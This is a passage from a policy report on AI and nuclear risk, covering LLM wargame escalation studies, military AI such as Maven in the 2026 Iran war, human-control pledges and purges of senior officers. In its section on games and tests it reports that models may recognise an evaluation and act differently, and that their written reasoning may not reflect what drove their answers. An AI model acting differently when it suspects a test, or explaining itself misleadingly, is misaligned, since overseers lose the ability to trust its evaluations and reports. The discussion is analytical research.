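Repetition accounts for part of the difference between Payne's results and the benchmark's. An average game in the tournament had about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. For 95 per cent of games to include one, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 per cent. Real choices are not independent, because one side's strike makes the other's more likely. The benchmark also has no opponent who can react.

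The remaining difference probably comes from the goals and rules. In Payne's game, players gain territory by escalating, and territory decides who wins. A threat against cities also gains its full value only after a player has used a nuclear weapon. The benchmark has no score, and models that recommend restraint get no information about whether their country lost.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) provides a small test of this explanation. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Giving that side an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms, led to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each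 version only a few times and can't say whether the goal, the free choice of moves or something else explains why their results differ from Payne's.

Models may also show more restraint in more realistic scenarios. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes hundreds of simulated runs, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, in which the model had to explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use usually came when a side was about to lose the conventional war, and it tended to stay limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. The article gives no rates to compare with Payne's.

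In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that models readily make nuclear threats because of the texts they learn from. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. This could explain the threats, but not why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently from one study to the next, since its training was presumably much the same throughout.

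League and Dawson propose an experiment to help settle the question. It would use one model and one scenario, and vary only whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs.

### Games, tests and real crises

None of these experiments had real consequences, and the models could often have inferred this. Touchent's prompt, for example, described the exercise as an academic simulation. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, but all nine played when the question was presented as a move in a board game. A high launch rate in a game may therefore overstate how often the same model would recommend a launch to someone who seemed to be asking seriously.

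A model may also treat a scenario as a test without being told it is one, and some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. A model may show more restraint than it would in real use if it treats the scenario as a safety evaluation, and less if it treats it as a strategy game. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and none of the nuclear studies measured this. Until a study does, a low rate of nuclear use is no more trustworthy than a high one.

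A model's written reasoning does not always show what led to its answer. This weakens one of Payne's main sources of evidence, the 780,000 words in which his models explained their choices. Payne recognises the problem but points out that the explanations often matched the behaviour. Claude, for example, gave reasons for stopping at threats against cities, and it never chose all-out nuclear war.

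Models may also be repeating historical accounts. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson describe, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board. The two leaders in Payne's experiment closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, so some of his models' reasoning may come from accounts of the Cold War. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same roles, which suggests that the historical setting did not determine the outcome.

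Developers have since released stronger models than any in these experiments, and there is little reason to expect the exact rates to apply to them. Sensitivity to goals and wording has been more consistent, appearing in models from both 2024 and 2026.

### What this means for advice to leaders

None of these researchers proposes that a language model should decide whether to launch. The experiments are more relevant to a model that summarises a crisis or drafts options for a leader. (The next section looks at whether governments use models this way.)

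A single answer from a model is a poor guide even to what that model would usually recommend. Jensen and colleagues advise researchers to repeat each question, shuffle the options and report how often the answers agree, and a crisis staff could do the same in minutes. But repetition does not reveal a bias that every run shares. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. Detecting such a bias requires something outside the model, such as a person who knows the opponent.

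The person who writes the prompt can strongly influence the advice. In these experiments, stating a goal of victory, adding a deadline or asking for analysis in a particular language may each have changed a model from cautious to aggressive. A leader in a real crisis would probably want to win and would certainly have a deadline, so the most natural prompt would include the conditions that seemed most dangerous in the games.

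Weak institutions could make this worse. Candid staff might tell the leader that different wordings produced conflicting answers, but staff chosen for loyalty could keep asking until the model recommended what the leader already wanted, then present that answer as independent analysis. Jensen and colleagues worry about a related misuse, in which military buyers use results like theirs to find the models that choose force most often.

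The same sensitivity could be useful, because a standing instruction to list ways to de-escalate would make it harder for hurried or frightened advisers to leave restraint out of the options. It shouldn't be the only instruction, since constant restraint can also be bad advice. In Payne's games without deadlines, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and exploited this.

None of these experiments measured how a model's advice changes what people do in a nuclear crisis. Officials might ignore a recommendation to use nuclear weapons but still believe the model's prediction that the enemy is about to strike, which would raise their estimate of p. Researchers could test this by giving teams of experienced officials the same simulated crisis with cautious advice, aggressive advice or none, and recording what they decide and how likely they think an attack is.

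## Military AI in use and the rules for nuclear weapons

No government has acknowledged using a language model to advise its leader on nuclear weapons. The closest documented case is from a conventional war, in which the US military chose targets in Iran in 2026 using software that included a language model. Outsiders studying nuclear forces have to rely on contracts, requests for proposals and officials' remarks, which show what governments want more often than what they have installed.

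### What nuclear-armed states have built

| State | In use | In development | Requested or planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Semi-automated missile detection and tracking | Software to remove false missile tracks (2024); AI for NC3 cybersecurity, stage unclear | A tool that merges sensor data and intelligence (2026) |
| Russia | Perimeter, a semi-automatic retaliation system | Poseidon, the self-steering nuclear drone | Nothing documented |
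| China | New warning satellites and radars, with no documented AI | Research on merging sensor readings | Nothing documented |
| India | Nothing documented | Nothing documented | A long-range warning radar from Russia, with no documented AI |
| United Kingdom, France, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | Nothing documented | Nothing documented | Nothing documented |

American warning systems already partly automate the detection and tracking of possible launches, but people interpret the results. According to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Agahi treats its success as an open question. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity but gives no details.

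Experts at a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026 said that AI was already part of some components of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They listed eight possible uses of AI in nuclear forces, including weapons research, maintenance, message routing and advice to the president. They thought using AI for research might carry less risk, while using it for decision support could carry extreme risk.

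China's warning network includes satellites, over-the-horizon radars and radars designed to detect stealth aircraft. Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet directly linked AI to this network. The Chinese research on merging sensor readings shows interest in using AI this way, but not that any such model is in service. Su and colleagues also think Pakistan has a strong incentive to use AI to react faster, after it had less than a minute to judge an incoming Indian missile in 2025, but that doesn't establish that Pakistan has a programme to do so.

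AI has had its clearest effect on a nuclear force through an opponent's weapons. In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian bombers, early-warning radars and early-warning aircraft. Russia did not treat this as the start of a nuclear attack, but it might have been less restrained if it had been expecting one from NATO.

### The Pentagon's plan to merge warning data

*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) is a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies. Responses were due September 24, 2026. DIU wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Each alert would include a confidence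 score and could go to an analyst, a process that a person supervises, or a fully automated process.

DIU does not mention nuclear command. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places the project in missile defence, where crews have to decide quickly which targets to fire their scarce interceptors at. Agahi discusses the project as a possible aid to nuclear warning. It could serve both purposes, since the people who would shoot down an incoming missile and the people who would tell the president about it both need to know it is coming.

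The intelligence reports are the most worrying input for nuclear warning. Suppose that in a crisis these reports already suggest an attack, and a satellite then registers something ambiguous. Software that merges the two could show a high confidence score, and an officer might read it as strong sensor evidence when much of it came from what analysts already believed. DIU requires the software to show its reasoning and the sources of its data, which would let the officer check, but American warning teams have only three minutes and might not do so.

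### Retaliation after an attack on the leadership

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, is a Soviet system from the 1980s for ordering retaliation after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Former Soviet officers describe it as semi-automatic. Leaders activate it in a crisis. If it then loses contact with the high command and its sensors detect nuclear explosions in the country, authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can launch rockets that fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. The officers say Soviet planners considered a version without a crew and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still on duty. Outsiders do not know whether Russia has since changed the crew's role or added modern AI.

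If this description is right, a false missile warning could not trigger Perimeter by itself, because the system waits for nuclear explosions. Perimeter might make a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who are confident that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on warning. The imaginary Russian system in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments was much more dangerous because it would not wait for an explosion.

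North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The strike would follow a plan decided in advance, which officers with standing orders could carry out, so the law does not necessarily mean that a computer would launch the missiles. There is no public evidence that North Korea has built a machine to do it.

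The trigger is still worrying because a conventional missile, or perhaps a cyberattack, could endanger a command system without any nuclear explosion. One team in Schneider and colleagues' wargame gave its commanders nearly the same order. Su and colleagues note that the law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively, before an attack lands.

### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces chose priority targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a program made by the American company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven began in 2017 as a way to sort drone footage. It now puts radar signals, satellite images, communications and other data on one map. It also suggests which unit should attack a target and with what weapon, and can draw up a new target list after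 reviewing damage reports. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), planning that used to take hours or days now takes minutes.

Maven had included Claude, Anthropic's language model, since late 2024. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (2026) reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and did not create targets directly. The government later barred Anthropic from military work because, according to Klare, the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

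US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 American targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These rates don't show how long anyone spent checking a target, because planners had presumably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. But even if reviewers were careful and only one target in 1,000 was a mistake, the American campaign would have included at least 13 mistaken targets.

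Strikes on the first day of the war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Informants may have done more than software to locate him, but other leaders will have noticed how quickly he was killed. Those with nuclear weapons now have a stronger motive to delegate launch authority or arrange for retaliation if they are killed.

The war also showed how leaders can overrate fast targeting. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A president who made the same mistake about a nuclear-armed rival could wrongly believe that a disarming strike would work. In the strike-or-wait model, that president would underestimate F.

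### What part AI played in the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Klare puts the death toll at more than 170, most of them children, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN count of 157. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

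The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so public knowledge of AI's role comes mainly from officials who spoke to journalists. Their accounts agree that the US records used for the strike still treated the school as part of a military base, which it had once been. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

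The officials' explanations of why nobody caught the error have changed over time:

- In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected ordinary human error.
- In July, three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained such alerts.
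- In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) and the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) summarised the findings. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag information that was out of date or inconsistent. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

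Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

The most likely explanation is that Maven passed on an old record and some staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was current. The aircraft experiments could not measure this form of automation bias. None of these accounts describes AI mistaking a picture of a school for a barracks. The July and September accounts do not fully agree, since staff are unlikely to have both waited for a warning and ignored several, but they may describe different software or different people.

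The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used outdated maps to locate a different building. Maven may have added speed and a mistaken belief that a person or a system had already checked the target.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the AI compares each record with recent images, but if it checks only the database that was wrong about the school, it will repeat the error.

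Unlike a target list, a nuclear warning depends more on live sensor data than on old records, and senior officers would give one warning far more attention than one target among 1,000. But merging warning data into a single picture could encourage the same assumption about who has checked what, and staff would have only minutes to discover that it was false.

### Whether AI already influences nuclear decisions

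Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. That month, AI Frontiers argued that no government was likely to let AI decide on a launch, because AI is still too easy to deceive and has too little data to learn from, and militaries have little need for it in nuclear strikes. In Iran, they had to repeatedly find moving targets, strike them and check the results, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

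The essay's main argument is that leaders have political reasons not to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Elected leaders would face outrage, and autocrats are even less willing to give up power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has authority to order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

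That study is good evidence of what the Chinese military wants from its ordinary suppliers, but the military might well not publish its most sensitive nuclear projects. Perimeter is a more serious problem for the political argument, because it shows that an autocratic government was willing to automate part of the launch process in case its leaders were dead. But the government apparently kept a crew in the bunker, so the argument seems right about the final decision.

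NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (September 2026) instead places the danger in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, which AI is already entering. Through them, AI could influence how leaders detect threats and judge an enemy's intentions. NTI doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up.

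These views are compatible. The Pentagon can give nuclear projects low priority while its intelligence analysts, who help explain a rival's actions in a nuclear crisis, use AI every day. AI Frontiers is probably right that a president would not follow a machine's advice against his or her own judgement, but an AI summary the president read that morning may have helped form that judgement.

Experts disagree about how much military AI affects nuclear assessments, and there is little direct evidence. NTI points to the use of AI in Ukraine and Iran but does not identify a nuclear assessment that AI changed. To settle the question, a government would have to find out which reports in a nuclear warning conference had passed through AI and whether the participants knew.

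### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects their statements.

| State | What it has said | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | In 2026: a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | What that person must see or check |
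| United Kingdom | In 2022: human political control at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use | What AI may do below the political level |
| France | In 2022, with the United States and United Kingdom: human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| China | In 2025: humans take ultimate responsibility, and relevant weapons stay under human control | Whether this covers warning and advice |
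| Russia | In 2026: human involvement and judgement play a decisive role | How much a machine may do before the role stops being decisive |
| India | In 2026: decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control | Whether this covers warning and advice |
| Pakistan | It supports human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it | How its own procedures apply the principle |

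Congress also wrote a version of the principle into law. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. This applies only after the president has decided, so missile crews who turned their keys would satisfy it even if AI had produced the entire warning. The American pledge of 2026 is broader because it includes "informing" the president.

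In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. According to AI Frontiers, the commitment was easy for both men because neither would have considered letting AI make that decision. If so, the statement changed little about what either country does. It could still reassure each country that the other does not plan to do this, and give later officials something specific to build on.

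AI could merge all the sensor data into a single confidence score without clearly breaking any of these promises. An officer could read the score to the president, who could order a launch for crews to carry out. This system would comply with section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement because people control the decision and its execution. It arguably meets the American pledge too, since a human passed on the information. But the people involved might not know whether the satellite and the radar agreed.

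The usual terms for human control do not cover how an analyst should check a warning. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" when a weapon needs a person to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" only supervises and can step in. Russia opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. That objection has some merit, but Russia could also help write a definition.

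The rules for conventional weapons are looser than those for nuclear weapons. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Su and colleagues note that the United States largely avoids the word "control". A drone that could attack a rival's missile launchers or warning radars might therefore have more autonomy than a nuclear weapon, even though its mistakes could start a nuclear crisis.

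Verification is harder still, because satellite images can show how many silos a state has but not whether a command centre's software needs a person's approval to act. Inspectors would need access to some of the state's most secret systems, and the state could change the software after they left. No nuclear-armed state is likely to accept such inspections soon. These states could more easily tell each other which tasks they reserve for people and how they test AI before using it, though a rival would have to take much of that on trust.

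Since then, states have mostly issued more statements. In 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed a summit document on military AI that repeats the language of the 2022 pledge. Russia and Pakistan stated their positions in replies to a UN resolution on military AI, and several states restated theirs for the 2026 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

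People outside these governments are pressing for a binding rule. On July 16, 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations, as Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Negotiators would have to define "reckless." The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) points out that a similar assembly's declaration in Chicago the year before made more specific proposals on human control.

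### Fail-safe reviews

A government can also examine its own systems without waiting for a treaty. NTI describes a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Reviewers of a warning centre might ask whether test data could reach live screens, as happened at NORAD in 1979, or whether one faulty chip could send false messages to several command posts.

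The United States carried out such a review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. Congress required a new independent review in the defence act for 2022, covering the weapons, the command system and missile warning. No other nuclear-armed state appears to have announced a completed one, and NTI wants all of them to do so. (A later section covers forecasters' estimates of how much this would reduce the risk.)

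According to NTI, AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. DIU's plan illustrates the problem with testing because it favours companies that can automatically retrain their models and deploy the new versions. Reviewers might approve one version and find a few months later that operators are using another. They would have to examine the process for approving updates as well as the software, and repeat some tests after every significant change.

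Reviewers would also have to look beyond the nuclear forces. Maven is a conventional targeting system, so a review limited to nuclear weapons and their command network could miss it, even if its assessments reached officers in a nuclear crisis. NTI says that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert. It would also need enough access to trace information from the sensor to the president, and enough independence to report if nobody had checked it.

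## Signs of weakening institutions in nuclear-armed states

A fail-safe review works only if the reviewers can report a dangerous fault without losing their jobs. Early-warning officers and generals need the same protection when they tell a leader something unwelcome. Several nuclear-armed states have recently dismissed senior officers in large numbers, weakened the bodies that check their leaders, or let agreements with rivals lapse. Outsiders can observe many of these changes but usually have to infer how they affect nuclear decisions.

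### Personalist leaders and conventional war

The broadest statistical evidence comes from conventional conflicts. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks sorted autocracies by whether insiders could hold the leader to account and whether those insiders were soldiers or civilians. She then used yearly data on pairs of states from 1946 to 1999 to compare how often each type started militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars. Autocracies with powerful civilian insiders started disputes about as rarely as democracies did, while personalist leaders and military juntas started more.

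Her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) adds that personalist leaders are more likely to lose the wars they start. Of the statistical findings, this comes closest to showing miscalculation directly. But personalist leaders often stay in office after a defeat, so some may knowingly accept worse odds than a leader who would lose office.

A typical pair of states has well under a 1 per cent chance of a new dispute in any year, and most disputes end without a war. If personalist rule doubled a chance of 0.4 per cent, it would still be only 0.8 per cent. For two hostile neighbours with a 20 per cent chance, the same doubling would matter much more, because it would raise the chance to 40 per cent.

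Weeks's categories suit stable regimes better than changing ones. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz instead scored how personalist each autocracy was in each year from 1946 to 2010. They used eight signs of personal power, such as whether the leader personally controls the security services and whether he imprisons officers without a fair trial. Wright, Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor calculated that personalist regimes made up 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 and about 40 per cent by the mid-2010s.

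Hardly any of these regimes had nuclear weapons. Weeks's data end before North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and the yearly scores end before Kim Jong Un and Xi Jinping took power. Nuclear weapons may also make such leaders more careful, because their own capitals are at stake, or bolder, because the weapons protect them from invasion. The link between personalist rule and nuclear miscalculation is therefore inferred from the observed link between personalist rule and conventional aggression. These studies also compare types of autocracy, so they offer little guidance about a democracy that loses only some of its checks.

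### What democracy scores measure

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tracks such losses. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the results up to the end of 2025.

| State | Finding |
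| --- | --- |
| United States | Score down 24% in one year; no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years |
| United Kingdom | Newly listed as becoming less democratic, with weaker academic freedom and more self-censorship in the media |
| India | An autocracy, with less investigation of the government by parliament and less criticism in the media |
| Pakistan | An autocracy, with more self-censorship in the media |
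| Russia | Less democratic than two decades ago |
| China and North Korea | Among the lowest scores in the world |
| France | Not among the seven EU members that are becoming less democratic |

The fall in the United States is the largest change in the table. Its score for legislative constraints, which measures Congress's ability to question, investigate and limit the president, fell by a third in 2025 to its lowest point in over a century. Scores for the conduct of elections remained stable.

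More than 4,200 scholars and other experts supply V-Dem's judgements. Usually at least five of them rate a country on a short scale for each question, such as whether its legislature would investigate the government for breaking the law. A statistical model then adjusts for raters who are stricter or less consistent than others, and gives a margin of error.

The index combines the answers with the formula 0.25E + 0.25L + 0.5EL. L is the average score for legislative constraints, judicial constraints and civil liberties. E is the score for elections and political freedoms, raised to the power 1.585 so that mediocre elections count for less. A country that scores 0.8 on elections and political freedoms and 0.9 on each part of L has an index of 0.72. If its legislative constraints alone fall by a third, to 0.6, the index falls by about 8 per cent, to 0.66. A fall of 24 per cent therefore requires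 other scores to fall too. Nord and colleagues report that American civil rights and freedom of expression are at their lowest levels in 60 years.

Critics question the experts' judgement. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective indicators, such as how often governing parties lose elections, showed little sign that democracy was declining worldwide, and that experts may just have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that leaders can weaken a democracy in ways such indicators miss. Advisers to the Indian government complained in 2022 that scores like these depend on the opinions of a few unnamed people. Growing pessimism may be a better explanation for a slow global decline in scores than for a 24 per cent fall in a single year, although American experts follow the same news and could all overreact to it.

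V-Dem's index does not measure nuclear procedure. The United States counted as a liberal democracy in 1979, when test data made hundreds of nonexistent missiles appear on NORAD's screens. Britain is listed because of changes in speech and the media, which are not evidence of how the Royal Navy would handle a doubtful order. Weaker legislative constraints in the United States would make no difference during a missile alarm, because Congress has no role in those minutes. Congress can act earlier, by demanding a fail-safe review or questioning officials under oath about how AI is used in a warning centre. V-Dem's experts observed a weaker Congress, but the claim that this makes a nuclear misjudgement more likely is a fairly indirect inference.

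### Dismissals in the United States

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) designs, builds and maintains American warheads. In February 2025 it dismissed probationary staff as part of wider cuts to the federal workforce. Officials told reporters that 300 to 350 of the agency's about 2,000 federal employees had lost their jobs. The Energy Department, which oversees the agency, said the number was below 50 and that most of the jobs were administrative. Within days the agency withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals, but managers had trouble reaching some of the people they wanted back.

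More staff left afterwards. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that over 130, including engineers and scientists, had accepted the government's offer of paid resignation. During the government shutdown that October, the NNSA sent about 1,400 employees home without pay and kept fewer than 400 at work. The shutdown was temporary, and contractors, who greatly outnumber the federal staff, do most of the hands-on work with warheads.

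These losses are only weakly linked to miscalculation, because NNSA staff do not assess missile warnings or advise the president in a crisis. Losing experienced safety engineers could make an accident more likely, but there is no evidence so far that it has. The way the cuts were made is more worrying than their size. Sources told CNN that the officials who ordered them did not seem to know that the agency looked after nuclear weapons. A similar mistake at a warning centre could remove the few people who know how a particular sensor tends to fail.

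Dismissals of senior officers bear more directly on a launch decision. In February 2025 President Trump removed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, less than halfway through a four-year term. The chairman should be on the call when a president considers a nuclear order. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also replaced the head of the navy and moved to replace the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. He said he did not want lawyers who were "roadblocks" to a president's orders. Officers who doubt that a nuclear order is legal would normally consult those lawyers.

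The dismissal of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, is the case closest to the problem of unwelcome warnings. In June 2025 his agency produced a preliminary assessment that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump had said the strikes "obliterated" it. Hegseth dismissed Kruse in August, and the Pentagon gave no detailed reason. The assessment may have been the reason, but that is an inference, as is any effect on what analysts now write. Still, an analyst who believes Kruse was fired for the assessment might leave doubts out of the next report.

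Dismissing a general can also make nuclear war less likely. President Truman properly exercised civilian control in 1951 when he removed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to extend the Korean War into China. The number of dismissals therefore matters less than the reasons for them and whether the successors feel free to disagree.

US presidents have had sole authority over nuclear weapons since Truman's time, so that authority is not itself a sign of decline. Since 2016, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed a law that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war, but Congress has never passed it. Without a legal check, safety depends more on advisers being willing to tell a president that the data look wrong, and recent dismissals may have made them less willing.

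### The purge of China's high command

China has lost far more of its senior officers. On January 24, 2026, its defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The investigations left the Central Military Commission with two active members, down from seven in 2023. They are Xi Jinping, its chairman, and Zhang Shengmin, a political officer who has spent his career in discipline and personnel and oversees the military's corruption investigations.

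CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026) lists 101 senior officers who have been dismissed or gone missing since 2022. The purge has affected about 52 per cent of the top 176 positions. China has confirmed only 36 of the 101 removals. The researchers inferred the others largely from absences, so some of the missing officers may be ill, retired or in new jobs.

Chinese nuclear orders probably pass through the parts of the military that the purge has hit hardest.

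| Link in the chain of command | Known changes |
| --- | --- |
| Central Military Commission | From seven members to two |
| Its joint operations command centre | Executive deputy director removed; other key posts vacant or in the hands of interim officers in early 2026 |
| Rocket Force headquarters | Leadership removed in July 2023; the next commander expelled in October 2025; an acting commander in early 2026 |

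Only the chairman can order a launch, so these vacancies would not stop an order from Xi, but they leave fewer experienced people to question the warning that prompted it. Wang Houbin, the Rocket Force commander expelled in 2025, had spent his career in naval aviation, which suggests that Xi was willing to give up some expertise to have an outsider clean up the missile force.

The purge of China's military began in the Rocket Force. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) compares the careers of 43 officers removed between 2023 and December 2025. Of the 15 removed before a speech by Xi in June 2024, 13 came from the Rocket Force or the department that buys equipment. Of the 25 known to have been removed after the speech, 21 came from elsewhere. Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, thinks investigators found corruption in the Rocket Force and then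 traced it to other parts of the military, with the aim of making the military ready to fight.

He considers other motives less convincing. Eighteen of the 43 had some career link to He Weidong, a purged vice-chairman, but most had no link to him or to Miao Hua, the other supposed leader of his faction. The idea that Xi was removing potential rivals best fits Zhang Youxia, who was powerful and close to Xi, but it explains less about the dozens of officers with no notable connection to Zhang.

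If Wuthnow is right, the purge could make Chinese nuclear forces safer in one respect, by exposing faults that the government can then repair. One such fault, rumoured since 2024, is missiles filled with water instead of fuel. But Xi cannot be sure that inspectors have found every fault. A leader who doubts that his missiles would survive an attack and work afterwards has more reason to launch on warning. No evidence shows that Xi thinks this way, so the link between these faults and launching on warning is an inference.

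#### Whether Xi still hears bad news

Thomas Christensen, a political scientist who contributed to the CSIS collection, suspects that some generals may have been removed because they doubted that the military could be ready for a war over Taiwan by 2027. If so, their successors have a strong incentive to report only good news to their superiors, and Xi could enter a crisis overconfident in his forces. *Corruption in the People's Liberation Army* (2026), a study from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, also concludes that the latest removals isolate Xi further from military advice. Wuthnow adds that Xi can no longer use the commission to hear generals' views and settle disagreements.

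Outsiders can see the removals, but they have no record of what anyone now tells Xi, so the successors' silence is an inference. Officials have also accused Zhang of disloyalty and corruption, and he reportedly faced a charge of passing nuclear secrets to the CIA, which Christensen considers probably false. Without a public account of the evidence, other generals have to guess which behaviour led to his removal. Some may decide that dishonest reports are as dangerous as honest ones, since investigators have been looking for officers who faked training results.

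Others see Xi in firmer control. In *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), a Straits Times article, James Char, a scholar in Singapore, said that the removal of Zhang's and Miao's protégés strengthened Xi's position. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence official, said in the same article that removing corrupt officers makes the armed forces more cohesive and effective. *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* (2026), published in *The Strategist*, suggests that Xi may be putting off major operations while he restores order.

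Both readings can be correct, because a leader whom everyone obeys can still be badly informed. Wuthnow comes close to this view. He thinks the purge shows that Xi can remove anyone, but also that he failed to stop corruption among officers he had promoted himself. Once a warning arrives, Xi's isolation matters more than his control, because he has to judge for himself whether to believe the warning.

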